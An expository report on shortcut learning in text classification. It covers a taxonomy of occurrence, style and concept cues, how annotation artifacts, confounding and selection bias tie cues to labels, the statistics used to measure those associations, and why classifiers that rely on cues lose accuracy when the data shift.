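# Shortcuts in text classification: occurrence, style and concept cues

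## What a shortcut is, and the three kinds of cue

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. The label may be a sentiment ("positive" or "negative"), a topic, an emotion, or a verdict such as "toxic" on an online comment. Developers collect texts that already have the right labels rather than writing rules by hand, and a training procedure adjusts a model until its answers match those labels as closely as possible.

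A model can usually match the labels in its training data in more than one way. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of beer reviews. Professional reviewers write formally and give lower marks than ordinary drinkers, who write casually. A model trained on such reviews may learn to rely on the register, meaning how formal the language is, instead of on what the reviewer thought of the beer. It would then mark a professional's review as negative even if the review called the beer's body "full and admirably balanced".

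### Genuine evidence, cues and shortcuts

Ordinary training has no defence against this. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, describe it as the standard procedure. For each training text xᵢ with label yᵢ, a loss function ℓ measures how far the model's prediction f(xᵢ) is from yᵢ. Training looks for the model with the lowest average loss over all n texts:

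(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The formula contains only the texts, the labels and the size of the errors, so a feature that lowers the average error helps whether or not it has anything to do with the task. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about pooled training data, where ERM cannot distinguish correlations that will last from those that will not.

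The *genuine evidence* in a text is the part that bears on the label as the task defines it. For single words, Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, offer a workable test, which is to swap the word for another that fits the same context and ask whether the label ought to change. In a film review, replacing "wonderful" can turn praise into complaint. Replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name does not change the verdict, even if most reviews that mention Spielberg are positive. The same test works on the beer reviews, where changing "full" to "watery" changes the opinion but rewriting a casual review in formal prose does not.

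Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates this with photographs of birds. A lake in the background is a shortcut if the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their bodies, but it is relevant evidence if the task is to sort birds by habitat. Likewise, a classifier meant to detect professional reviewers should use register.

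A *cue* is any feature of a text that is statistically associated with a label but is not genuine evidence for it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) defines a feature as associated with a label when the probability of the label given the feature differs from the label's overall probability. For example, if half of all beer reviews are negative but 90% of the formal ones are, formality is associated with the negative label. The strength of the association does not affect whether a feature is a cue. Formality would still be a cue if every formal review in the data were negative, because formality is not an opinion about beer.

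A *shortcut* is a cue that a trained model uses to predict the label. Finding a cue in a dataset does not show that a model trained on it uses that cue. Ravuru and Srivastava give an example from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The word "never" is associated with contradiction in that dataset, but BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, might not rely on the word after training on the data. To find out, one has to look at the model's behaviour. The most informative texts contain the cue but have a different label, like the formal positive reviews in the beer example.

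The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the correlation in the training data, which is close to what this report calls a cue. Other common names are "spurious correlation", "artifact", "bias" and "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was watching the faces of the people asking them.

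### Four kinds of test data

How much a shortcut harms a model depends on how the cue relates to the labels in the test data. Suppose the training set holds 1,000 beer reviews, 500 positive and 500 negative, and that 90% of the negative reviews are formal while 90% of the positive ones are casual. A very crude model could ignore what the reviews say about the beer and answer "negative" to formal reviews and "positive" to casual ones.

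| Test condition | The beer reviews in the test set | Accuracy of the crude model |
|---|---|---|
| Cue as in training | 90% of negative reviews are formal, 90% of positive ones casual | 90% |
| Cue absent | All reviews share one neutral tone | It has nothing to go on |
| Cue unrelated to the label | Half the reviews with each label are formal | 50% |
| Cue reversed | 90% of positive reviews are formal, 90% of negative ones casual | 10% |

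Test data are *in-distribution* when cues and labels go together as they did in training. The other three conditions are all *out-of-distribution*, so the term is ambiguous on its own. The same model can have an "out-of-distribution accuracy" of 50% in one condition and 10% in another. Zhou and colleagues call a test set with the cue reversed an *anti-test set*.

Three of the conditions lie on one scale, as the set-up of *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (2024) shows. In training, 90% of the negative texts end in the meaningless string "xxxx" and 10% in "yyyy", and the proportions are reversed for positive texts. The test sets lower the 90% to 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. At 50% the strings carry no information about the label, and at 10% they predict the wrong label as reliably as they predicted the right one in training.

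Removing a cue is different from making it unrelated to the label, and it can be difficult. When the label is a person's occupation and the cue is gender, Matton and colleagues suggest removing every reference to gender from the biography, but they caution that a truly neutral version may be impossible to find. Register can't be removed either, since every review has some tone. Deleting a single word is possible, but it can bias the model's predictions. Suppose "honestly" appears in every five-star review in the training data and in no one-star review. A model that relies on the word also learns that a review *without* it never gets five stars, so deleting it everywhere pushes the model towards low ratings. Making the cue unrelated to the label avoids both difficulties, because the cue stays in the texts but no longer helps predict the label.

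In research on images, *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) uses an object's surface texture as the cue. It includes test sets where the texture matches the object, conflicts with it or is suppressed, and another that keeps the texture but removes most of the object. This last set shows what the model does when little besides the cue remains.

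### Accuracy group by group

We can also detect a shortcut with a single test set if we look beyond average performance. Sagawa and colleagues divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and cue value, so two labels and two registers give four groups. The table uses invented figures to show how a model somewhat better than the crude one might do on 1,000 in-distribution reviews.

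| | Casual review | Formal review |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 98% correct (of 450) | 40% correct (of 50) |
| **Negative** | 60% correct (of 50) | 98% correct (of 450) |

The model gets 932 of the 1,000 reviews right, an average accuracy of about 93%. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest figure in the table, is 40%, for positive reviews by professionals. Random guessing would get about 50% of those right. Wang and Culotta call the texts in which the cue helps the classifier the majority group, and those in which it misleads the classifier the minority group. Here the minority group is 100 of the 1,000 reviews, too few to lower the average much.

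The same counts also give the *cue-only accuracy*, which is the accuracy of the best rule that uses only the cue. For register, that rule labels casual reviews "positive" and formal ones "negative", and it is right for 900 of the 1,000 reviews, or 90%. The model's 93% accuracy looks less impressive given that it is only three percentage points higher.

Worst-group accuracy has practical drawbacks. With only 50 formal positive reviews, a single review moves that group's score by two percentage points. Evaluators also need to know the cue in advance and mark every test text for it. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) points out that this is costly and not always feasible. Crossing labels with cues also increases the number of groups. MNLI's three labels, each with or without negation words, make six.

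### The framework and its seven types

So far "cue" has covered a director's name, a meaningless string and a tone of voice, and there is no obvious reason a model should treat these alike. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, by Yuqing Zhou, Ruixiang Tang, Ziyu Yao and Ziwei Zhu, presents a framework for sorting them. They released it in September 2024, and it appeared that November in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to a yearly conference on language processing.

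Zhou and colleagues were reacting to tests that plant crude tokens in the text. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023), which shares an author with the framework, plants triggers such as the letters "cf", a dollar sign, and the sentence "This is a sentence trigger." Zhou and colleagues object that such insertions are unrealistic, easy to detect and unlikely to mislead a sophisticated language model, so resistance to them is weak evidence that a model will resist the subtler regularities of real text.

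This seems fair as a criticism of planted tokens, but too sweeping as a description of earlier research. The studies that Zhou and colleagues cite at this point include Wang and Culotta's, whose "Spielberg" is a word that reviewers really wrote. They also include *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks* (Liusie, Raina and colleagues, 2022), which deliberately avoided planting anything and studied how ordinary words such as "and", "of" and "the" are spread across labels. Earlier work had also covered style. Tang and colleagues had tried Shakespearean and biblical English as triggers, and *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) had already listed four biases: lexical, overlap, position and style. Overlap concerns tasks that compare two texts, and position concerns where in a passage an answer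 sits, so neither has much to do with classifying a single review. The list has no entry for the subjects a text discusses.

The framework divides cues into three classes. An *occurrence cue* is the presence of a certain term, any of its synonyms, or any word from a category. A *style cue* is the text's register or a particular author's way of writing. A *concept cue* is a subject the text discusses, or the attitude expressed toward that subject, when the label concerns something else.

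Concept cues require a task with a narrower label than "positive", such as the rating for one aspect of a beer. Users of the website BeerAdvocate, a source of data for *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (2012), rate a beer's look, smell, taste and feel separately. The task can therefore be to predict only the rating for feel, or palate, from a review that also describes the smell. In the table below, the label is always the palate rating, and the examples are invented.

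| Class | Type | What goes with the label in training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Single term | One word, phrase or sentence | "Anyway" turns up mostly in positive reviews: "Anyway, silky and rich." |
| Occurrence | Synonym | Any of several expressions with the same meaning | "In short", "in brief" and "to sum up" all turn up mostly in positive reviews. |
| Occurrence | Category | Any word of a certain kind | Positive reviews name a month ("I had this in March"), negative ones a weekday ("I had this on a Tuesday"). |
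| Style | Register | Formal or casual language | "The texture is regrettably thin" is negative; "so smooth, loved it" is positive. |
| Style | Author | The manner of a particular writer | Positive reviews sound like Jane Austen: "Its body was universally allowed to be agreeable." |
| Concept | Concept occurrence | Whether the text discusses a certain subject, whatever it says about it | Positive reviews tend to mention the price, high or low: "Four pounds a bottle. Creamy." |
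| Concept | Concept correlation | The attitude to another subject | Praise for the smell accompanies praise for the palate: "Gorgeous aroma. Creamy." |

The two concept types are easy to confuse. In concept occurrence, the cue is that a review discusses a topic such as price, whether to complain or to compliment. In concept correlation, every review may discuss the smell, and the cue is whether the reviewer liked it. According to Zhou and colleagues, nobody had investigated concept occurrence or synonyms before.

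Alongside the framework, they built a benchmark by planting cues in existing datasets. *Shortcut strength*, written λ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how closely a cue follows the label. In Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, for example, they insert "honestly" into none of the one-star reviews and, at λ = 1, into 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of those with two, three, four and five stars. Lower values of λ reduce these percentages in proportion, so at λ = 0.6 the word appears in 60% of five-star reviews.

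Even when λ is 1, the cue does not fully determine the label. If all five ratings are equally common, the best rule that uses only "honestly" predicts five stars when the word is present and one star when it is absent. This rule is right for every five-star and one-star review and wrong for all the others, so the cue-only accuracy is 40%, compared with 20% for guessing.

Zhou and Zhu have since used the types to choose datasets for testing a new training method, which is probably the most practical use for such a scheme. The scheme does not cover everything, however. For example, Liusie and colleagues mention that positive reviews in a dataset might be longer than negative ones. Length would then be a cue by the definition above, but it has no obvious place among the seven types.

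## How a cue becomes tied to a label

Cues can arise without anyone planting them. Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms that can tie a cue to a label. Their terms come from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021). In the diagrams below, arrows point from cause to effect.

- **Label-generated feature:** label → cue. The label itself produces the cue.
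- **Confounding:** label ← common cause → cue. Something else influences both.
- **Selection bias:** label → inclusion in the dataset ← cue. Neither influences the other, but both affect which texts the dataset contains.

These do not cover annotators who react to the cue when they assign the label (cue → recorded label). Language models that write or label training texts can reproduce several of these patterns.

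### The label shapes the text

The best-documented examples come from natural language inference, the sentence-pair task behind MNLI. SNLI, an older dataset for the same task, takes the first sentence of each pair from photo captions. For both datasets, crowd workers read a sentence and wrote three more to fit labels they already knew: one that had to be true given the first, one that might be true, and one that could not be true.

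Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, argue that workers used a few tricks to write sentences quickly. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Adding a negation contradicts almost anything, so "no", "never" and "nobody" became signs of contradiction. So did "sleeping", which contradicts any activity, and "cat", probably because many of the photographs show dogs. For sentences that had to be true, workers replaced "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For sentences that might be true, they added a reason or a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns *annotation artifacts*.

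The tricks also affected sentence length. Half of the SNLI sentences with twelve or more words or punctuation marks are neutral, meaning they might be true, while about half of those with five or fewer are entailments, meaning they must be true. A simple classifier given only the workers' sentences, without the captions, labeled 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

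Annotation instructions may help tie a word to a label. The SNLI guidelines showed workers the sentence "Two dogs are running through a field" and gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a sentence that must then be true (entailment). "Animal" and "outdoors" are both among the five words most strongly tied to the entailment label. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers, which is plausible, but they did not test whether a different example would change the words.

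*IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, offers some evidence that the writing process affects which words become tied to a label. The three words most strongly tied to contradiction are all negations in the sentences by lay writers, but only one of the top three is a negation in the sentences by experts. The comparison does not separate the effect of the experts' skill from that of the protocol they followed. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds that negation is not associated with contradiction in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

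A feature is not necessarily a cue just because the label causes it. A reviewer who enjoyed a film writes "wonderful" *because* they enjoyed it, and the word is genuine evidence. To create a feature that the label causes but that is certainly not genuine evidence, Grunenwald and colleagues insert one of two neutral words, "moon" or "sun", before common words such as "the" and "of" in book reviews. The choice depends on whether readers found the review helpful.

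### A common cause lies behind both

In the beer reviews, the common cause is the reviewer's profession. Professionals write formally and, separately, give lower marks, so formality and low marks can occur together even if neither affects the other.

Suppose professionals write half of 1,000 reviews and ordinary drinkers write the rest. Professionals write formally 90% of the time and give a negative verdict 80% of the time, whether or not the review is formal. Drinkers write formally 10% of the time and give a negative verdict 20% of the time, again regardless of register. The dataset then has 500 formal reviews, 450 by professionals and 50 by drinkers. Of these, 360 + 10 = 370 are negative, or 74%, compared with 50% of all reviews. Register therefore predicts the verdict in the pooled data, even though the two are unrelated within each group.

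One way to check this is to compare texts that share the suspected common cause. If the association disappears among professionals and among drinkers, profession probably explains it. But datasets often don't record the common cause. Veitch and colleagues give the example of romantic-comedy fans who rate all films more generously than horror fans do. A dataset of reviews might record the film's genre but not the reviewer's tastes.

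The strength of a confounded cue depends partly on how closely it follows the common cause. Grunenwald and colleagues vary this by inserting a word that fails to match the hidden common cause in 1% of one set of training texts and 10% of another, while keeping the common cause's influence on the label the same. In the beer example, this would be like professionals at one magazine writing casually more often than those at another, without rating the beer any higher.

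### Selection ties them together

Abusive posts are rare. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that they make up between 0.1% and 3% of tweets, so a random sample would contain very few. Developers therefore look where they expect to find abuse. In 2016, for example, Waseem and Hovy released a dataset of about 16,000 tweets, 35% of them abusive, which they had collected by searching Twitter for words likely to occur alongside abuse.

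Many of those tweets discuss women in sport, especially whether women should be football commentators, and many of these are sexist. As a result, "football", "sport", "announcer" and "commentator" appear almost exclusively in abusive tweets. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 other random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It marked 70% as abusive, but at most 5% were abusive when checked by hand.

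Searching by topic is not quite enough to produce this. For a cue z and a label y, Bayes' theorem gives the share of label y among the texts with the cue that the collector keeps:

P(y | z, kept) = P(y | z) × P(kept | y, z) / P(kept | z)

If the chance of keeping a text depends only on the cue, the last two terms cancel and the share does not change. A fair sample of all football tweets would still be about 5% abusive. The association changes only if the collector's method favours one label within the topic. For example, a search might find arguments about female commentators but miss ordinary talk about matches. Suppose 50 of 1,000 football tweets are abusive, and the collector keeps all 50 but only one in fifty of the other 950. The dataset then contains 50 abusive football tweets and 19 harmless ones, so 72% of its football tweets are abusive.

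Selection can also tie a label to particular authors. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's data, and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones. A classifier can do well on such data by learning how those few people write or what they write about. Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author and adding random tweets that contain words suspected of being cues.

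Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, question how much the sampling method matters. Wiegand and colleagues had compared datasets from different websites, so Razo and Kübler drew both random and topic-based samples from the same source. They measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses abusive posts or flags harmless ones. F1 for abusive posts fell from 66 with random samples to 52 with topic-based ones on Wikipedia comments, and from 34 to 29 on comments from the platform Civil Comments. The gap between the two sources is larger than either drop, which supports their view that the source can matter more than the sampling method. These results do not undermine the football finding, because F1 measures how well a classifier detects abuse, not how strongly topic words are associated with it. Razo and Kübler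 also chose posts by topic word alone, which leaves the share of abuse within a topic unchanged.

Selecting which texts to keep can also create a cue that no word search would find. Grunenwald and colleagues kept mostly long descriptions of romances and short descriptions of thrillers from a collection of film plots, which made length predict genre without any change to the text.

### Annotators react to the cue

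The labels in the examples so far can all be correct. Gururangan and colleagues make this point about annotation artifacts, which skew the mix of examples without making any single example wrong. Labels may be wrong, however, when the cue affects the annotator's judgement. Suppose an annotator marks "That goal was bloody brilliant" as toxic but would have accepted "That goal was really brilliant". The swear word caused the recorded label, although it has no bearing on whether the comment attacks anyone.

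An experiment can test for this directly by changing what annotators pay attention to while keeping the texts the same. Razo and Kübler describe a 2019 study by Sap and co-authors in which annotators marked fewer posts in African-American English as abusive when prompted to consider the writer's dialect and race.

Grunenwald and colleagues build something similar into their confounding experiments. For half of the texts, they draw a hidden class at random. They usually replace the true label with this class if the two differ, and they insert a word that nearly always indicates the hidden class. They count this as confounding because the hidden class influences both the word and the recorded label. With annotators, the cue itself can influence the label, so the causal diagram differs, but the training data look very similar.

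Skewed labels are harder to deal with than a skewed sample. If the same annotators label the test set, a model that has learned their prejudice is marked correct for repeating it. Adding more of their labelled texts does not help either. Different annotators, or the same ones with better instructions, have to label the texts again.

### A language model writes the text

A language model can write the examples instead of a crowd worker. If a developer asks it for 1,000 negative reviews and 1,000 positive ones, the label again comes before the text, and any phrase the model uses more often in one set becomes tied to that set's label.

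Zhou and colleagues deliberately did something similar, using Llama2-70b, a language model from Meta, to rewrite existing reviews in a formal or casual register depending on the label. At the highest shortcut strength, every five-star Yelp review became formal and every one-star review casual. This shows that instructions to a language model can spread a style cue through a whole class, but it doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

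A developer might also use generated text for only one label, for instance to make up for a shortage of abusive posts. Then anything that distinguishes the language model's writing from people's writing would help predict "abusive". If the language model assigns labels instead of writing texts, a cue may influence its judgement, as it may with human annotators.

### Measuring the association

Three measures are common. All of them start from counts of how often a feature appears with each label.

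The *odds ratio* compares the odds of a label when a feature is present with the odds when it is absent. If a word appears in *a* positive texts and *b* negative ones, and is missing from *c* positive texts and *d* negative ones, its odds ratio for "positive" is (*a*/*b*)/(*c*/*d*). A value of 1 means no association. Ravuru and Srivastava report an odds ratio of 2.86 for the word "never" and the label "contradiction" in MNLI.

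*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI = log [P(word, label) / (P(word) P(label))] = log [P(label | word) / P(label)]

A value of 0 means no association. The table below uses logarithms to base 2.

The *z-statistic*, which Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, apply to words, also takes into account how much data there is:

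z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of texts that contain the word, p̂ is the share of them with the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information. With two equally common labels, p₀ is 0.5. If a word appears in 100 texts and 65 are positive, the numerator is 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15 and the denominator is √(0.25/100) = 0.05. This gives z = 3, which means the observed share is three standard errors above the expected one.

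The table compares four invented words in a dataset of 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts.

| Texts with the word | Of these, positive | Odds ratio | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 (100%) | Infinite | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 65 (65%) | 1.87 | 0.38 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 650 (65%) | 1.99 | 0.38 | 9.5 |
| 5,000 | 2,700 (54%) | 1.38 | 0.11 | 5.7 |

PMI and the odds ratio both rank the word with three appearances first, although three positive texts in a row could easily be luck. Gururangan and colleagues avoid this by adding 100 to every count before computing PMI. The rare word's counts then go from 3 and 0 to 103 and 100, and its PMI drops to about 0.02. The z-statistic needs no such adjustment, but it measures the evidence for an association, not its strength. It ranks the word at 54% above the word at 65% in 100 texts only because the word at 54% is so common. It therefore makes sense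 to report z together with PMI or the odds ratio.

For one word chosen in advance, chance alone would produce a z of 3 or higher only about once in 740 tries. But Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, so about 38 would pass 3 by luck. Their correction for the number of tests raises the threshold to about 5, which a word at 65% would reach only after about 280 appearances. Ravuru and Srivastava instead split the data, look for associations in one part, and keep only those that also hold in the other.

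Adding more data from the same source does not remove an artifact. Gardner and colleagues model human bias as a form of rejection. Suppose texts containing "amazing" are at first half positive and half negative, and the person building the dataset rejects each negative one with probability r and draws again. The dataset then gains, on average, 1 − r negative texts for every positive one, so the positive share is 1/(2 − r). An r of 0.46 gives the 65% in the table. That share stays the same as the dataset grows, while z increases with the square root of n.

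Large datasets therefore reveal slight but well-supported associations. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for the neutral label are "for" and "to", which fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose. Such associations may also affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model trained on SNLI, comparing the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 lowest. On average, the model assigned that label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-z words. A single word is a strange input, as they acknowledge, so the effect could differ in whole sentences.

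### Is every correlation with a single word an artifact?

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a language-understanding task *every* correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, including the one between "amazing" and positive reviews. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can be negated or sarcastic and would not judge a review by that word alone. The researchers call a task a *competency problem* if no single feature by itself gives any information about the label, and they want datasets to come as close to this as possible.

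The claim depends on what the dataset is for. Gardner and colleagues accept that using the word "amazing" is sensible if the aim is only to classify film reviews accurately. They object to it when the aim is to find out whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

Eisenstein (2022) replies in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this lumps together two very different things. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" might correlate with positive reviews. But it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, and much harder to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. By a swap test, "pizza" is a cue because replacing it with "movie" doesn't change the verdict, while "amazing" is genuine evidence because replacing it with "greasy" reverses the verdict.

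Eisenstein also shows how unnatural a dataset without single-word correlations would be. Suppose every review says that something "was great", "was disappointing", "wasn't great" or "wasn't disappointing", positive and negative reviews are equally common, and 10% of each contain a negation. Then 90% of the reviews containing "great" are positive, even without any bias in how the data was written or labeled. To bring this down to 50% without making negation itself a clue, half of the reviews in each class would have to contain a negation, so that "wasn't disappointing" was as common as "was great". "Great" would then not predict the label on its own, but it would still matter to the meaning, because swapping it for "disappointing" would reverse the verdict.

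Eisenstein concludes that we should concentrate on words that are both correlated with the label and replaceable without changing what the label should be. Statistics can find the correlations, but deciding whether replacing a word should change the label requires knowledge of the task. This rule is more useful for cleaning a dataset because it does not require removing words like "amazing".

Negation is a difficult case for this test. Deleting "not" from a sentence often does change the right answer, so "not" passes as genuine evidence. Yet a model that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds "not", regardless of the other sentence, is taking a shortcut. Eisenstein admits that neither correlation nor the swap test singles out negation words. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) treats features like this, on which the label does depend, as a separate type and argues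 that they are more common in language tasks than irrelevant ones. A model should not simply ignore such a word, because the problem is using it without its context.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that any word can mislead a model but doubt that balancing the data solves this. They give a tiny training set with two positive texts, "very good" and "not bad", and two negative ones, "very bad" and "not good". Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word is informative. A model can still memorise that "very good" is positive, and then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing pairs of words as well would prevent this, but it would also leave nothing to learn from, because only the pairs predict the label in this dataset. In general, if you balance every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, nothing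 predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove the cues and keep the evidence.

Partial balancing can also create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" leaves the word mostly in the other two classes, so it becomes a cue for them. According to Gardner and colleagues' analysis, edits to texts should change the label about half the time to avoid a similar problem. In a set of edited yes/no questions, the label changed in roughly 40% of cases, and most of the single-word artifacts disappeared. In a set of edited film reviews, the label changed every time, and the artifacts were about as common as before.

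Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that some correlations are worth learning. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else should assume so. A model trained on perfectly balanced data would not learn this default. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather train models on more examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and let the models decline to answer when a text is unclear. They make an exception for social stereotypes, such as the association between gender and occupation, which they think it is right to stop a model from learning at all.

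## Why cues lower accuracy when the data change

Cues would do some harm even with a perfect training procedure and unlimited data. A cue improves predictions as long as new texts resemble the training texts, so the most accurate predictor uses it, and then makes more errors when the association between the cue and the label changes.

### The best predictor uses the cue

Suppose again that half the beer reviews are positive and that register agrees with the label in 90% of them. Suppose also that among reviews with the same label, register has nothing to do with what the reviewer says about the beer. Bayes' theorem then allows a predictor to add up the two kinds of evidence, provided it measures them in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of "positive":

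total log-odds = log-odds from the genuine evidence + ln [P(cue | positive) / P(cue | negative)]

The last term is ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2, for a casual review and −2.2 for a formal one. The predictor outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. If the words of a casual review favour "negative" by 3 to 1, they contribute −ln 3, or about −1.1, so the total is about +1.1 and the output is still "positive". The cue determines the output whenever the words favour the opposite label by less than 9 to 1.

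The drop in accuracy depends on how many texts are that unclear. Suppose the words settle the label in 60% of texts and point to one label at odds of 3 to 1 in the other 40%. A predictor that used only this genuine evidence would be right about all of the first group and 75% of the second, for an accuracy of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 90%. The best in-distribution predictor follows the cue on the unclear texts. If the cue agrees with the label in a share *q* of the test texts, that predictor's accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4*q*.

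| How often the cue agrees with the label in the test data | Genuine evidence only | Genuine evidence and cue |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 90% | 96% |
| 75% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% (unrelated to the label) | 90% | 80% |
| 10% (reversed) | 90% | 64% |

Using the cue raises accuracy by six percentage points in-distribution but lowers it by 26 when the cue is reversed. Using the cue doesn't change accuracy when it is 75% reliable, the same as the weak evidence it replaces. Even in-distribution, the predictor correctly classifies only 60% of the texts in which the cue misleads, because it gets every unclear one wrong.

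Real text classifiers show the same trade-off. Grunenwald and colleagues compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that penalises reliance on features whose relationship to the label differs between training sets. They ran nine experiments, deliberately tying a cue to the label in each. IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ordinary training in-distribution and 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate when the cue was reversed.

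Weak cues that are harmless alone can lower accuracy when they combine. A cue that agrees with the label 70% of the time gives odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1 (log-odds of 0.85), which is too weak to override opposing evidence of 3 to 1. But if two such cues are unrelated among texts with the same label and both point the same way, their combined odds are 49 to 9, or about 5.4 to 1, which is enough to override that evidence. In the example, the best predictor would then score 92% in-distribution and 76% with both cues reversed.

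### When the cue is missing

In the table the cue always points to one label or the other. If a cue can be absent, its absence contributes a term of its own:

ln [P(absent | positive) / P(absent | negative)]

If the cue is absent equally often from both classes, this is ln 1 = 0. The predictor then uses only the genuine evidence and scores 90%, so the missing cue does no harm.

The result is different if a cue's absence was informative in training, as with the planted word "honestly". If a word appears in 90% of positive texts and 10% of negative ones, its presence adds ln 9 in favour of "positive" and its absence adds ln 9 in favour of "negative". If someone deletes the word from every test text, the predictor labels all the unclear texts negative, so its accuracy is 100% on negative texts and 60% on positive ones, or 80% overall.

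A rarer word can be just as strong a cue without causing this problem. If a word appears in 18% of positive texts and 2% of negative ones, its presence still adds ln 9. Its absence adds only ln(0.82/0.98), or about −0.18. That is too small to override even weak evidence, so deleting the word leaves accuracy at 90%.

Blanking out part of an image can cause the same difficulty. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 as the cue in the top half and the object to classify in the bottom half. They blacked out the top half, but noted that a model might still use it. A 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0, so an empty space looks more like a 1.

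### Why models use cues they do not need

The log-odds calculation explains why a model uses a cue when the text leaves some doubt about the label. Models often use cues even when the genuine evidence always determines the label, although the best predictor would gain nothing from them. In Waterbirds, a standard dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, the bird's body determines the label, yet models also rely on whether the background is land or water. Most research on why this happens uses images or artificial data, so its findings may not hold for text.

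Part of the explanation is that some features are easier to learn than others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it. The researchers gave each artificial example two hidden numbers that were both associated with the label, and mixed them into a list of 100 numbers. Scaling up one of the hidden numbers before mixing made it more available. When both were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive.

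Hermann and colleagues compared each network with the best possible classifier and counted only reliance on a cue beyond that classifier's. Deeper networks had more of this excess reliance. On Waterbirds, the researchers made the bird predict the label 99% of the time and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on photographs whose background didn't match the bird fell much further than it would have for the best classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some of the lost accuracy.

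Hermann and colleagues count repetition as one way to make a feature more available. By that reasoning, register should be highly available because it shows in nearly every sentence of a review, while the reviewer may state the complaint only once. This seems plausible, but they did not run tests on text.

Once a model has learned a cue, training pushes it less strongly towards the genuine evidence, because there is less error left to learn from. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes how the loss flattens out on the examples that the cue already fits. The usual loss for classifiers is *cross-entropy*, which is −ln of the probability the model gives the correct label. Each text pushes on the model's score with a strength of 1 minus that probability.

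Suppose register agrees with the label in 900 of 1,000 beer reviews. Each review pushes the model towards the genuine evidence by an amount equal to the probability the model gives the wrong label. Before training, the model gives each label a probability of 50%, so the total push is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. If it then learns to give 90% to whichever label the register suggests, the 900 reviews that fit the cue contribute 0.1 each and the other 100 contribute 0.9 each, for a total of 90 + 90 = 180. The push has fallen by almost two thirds, and half of what remains comes from 100 reviews, which a large model can fit by memorising their peculiarities.

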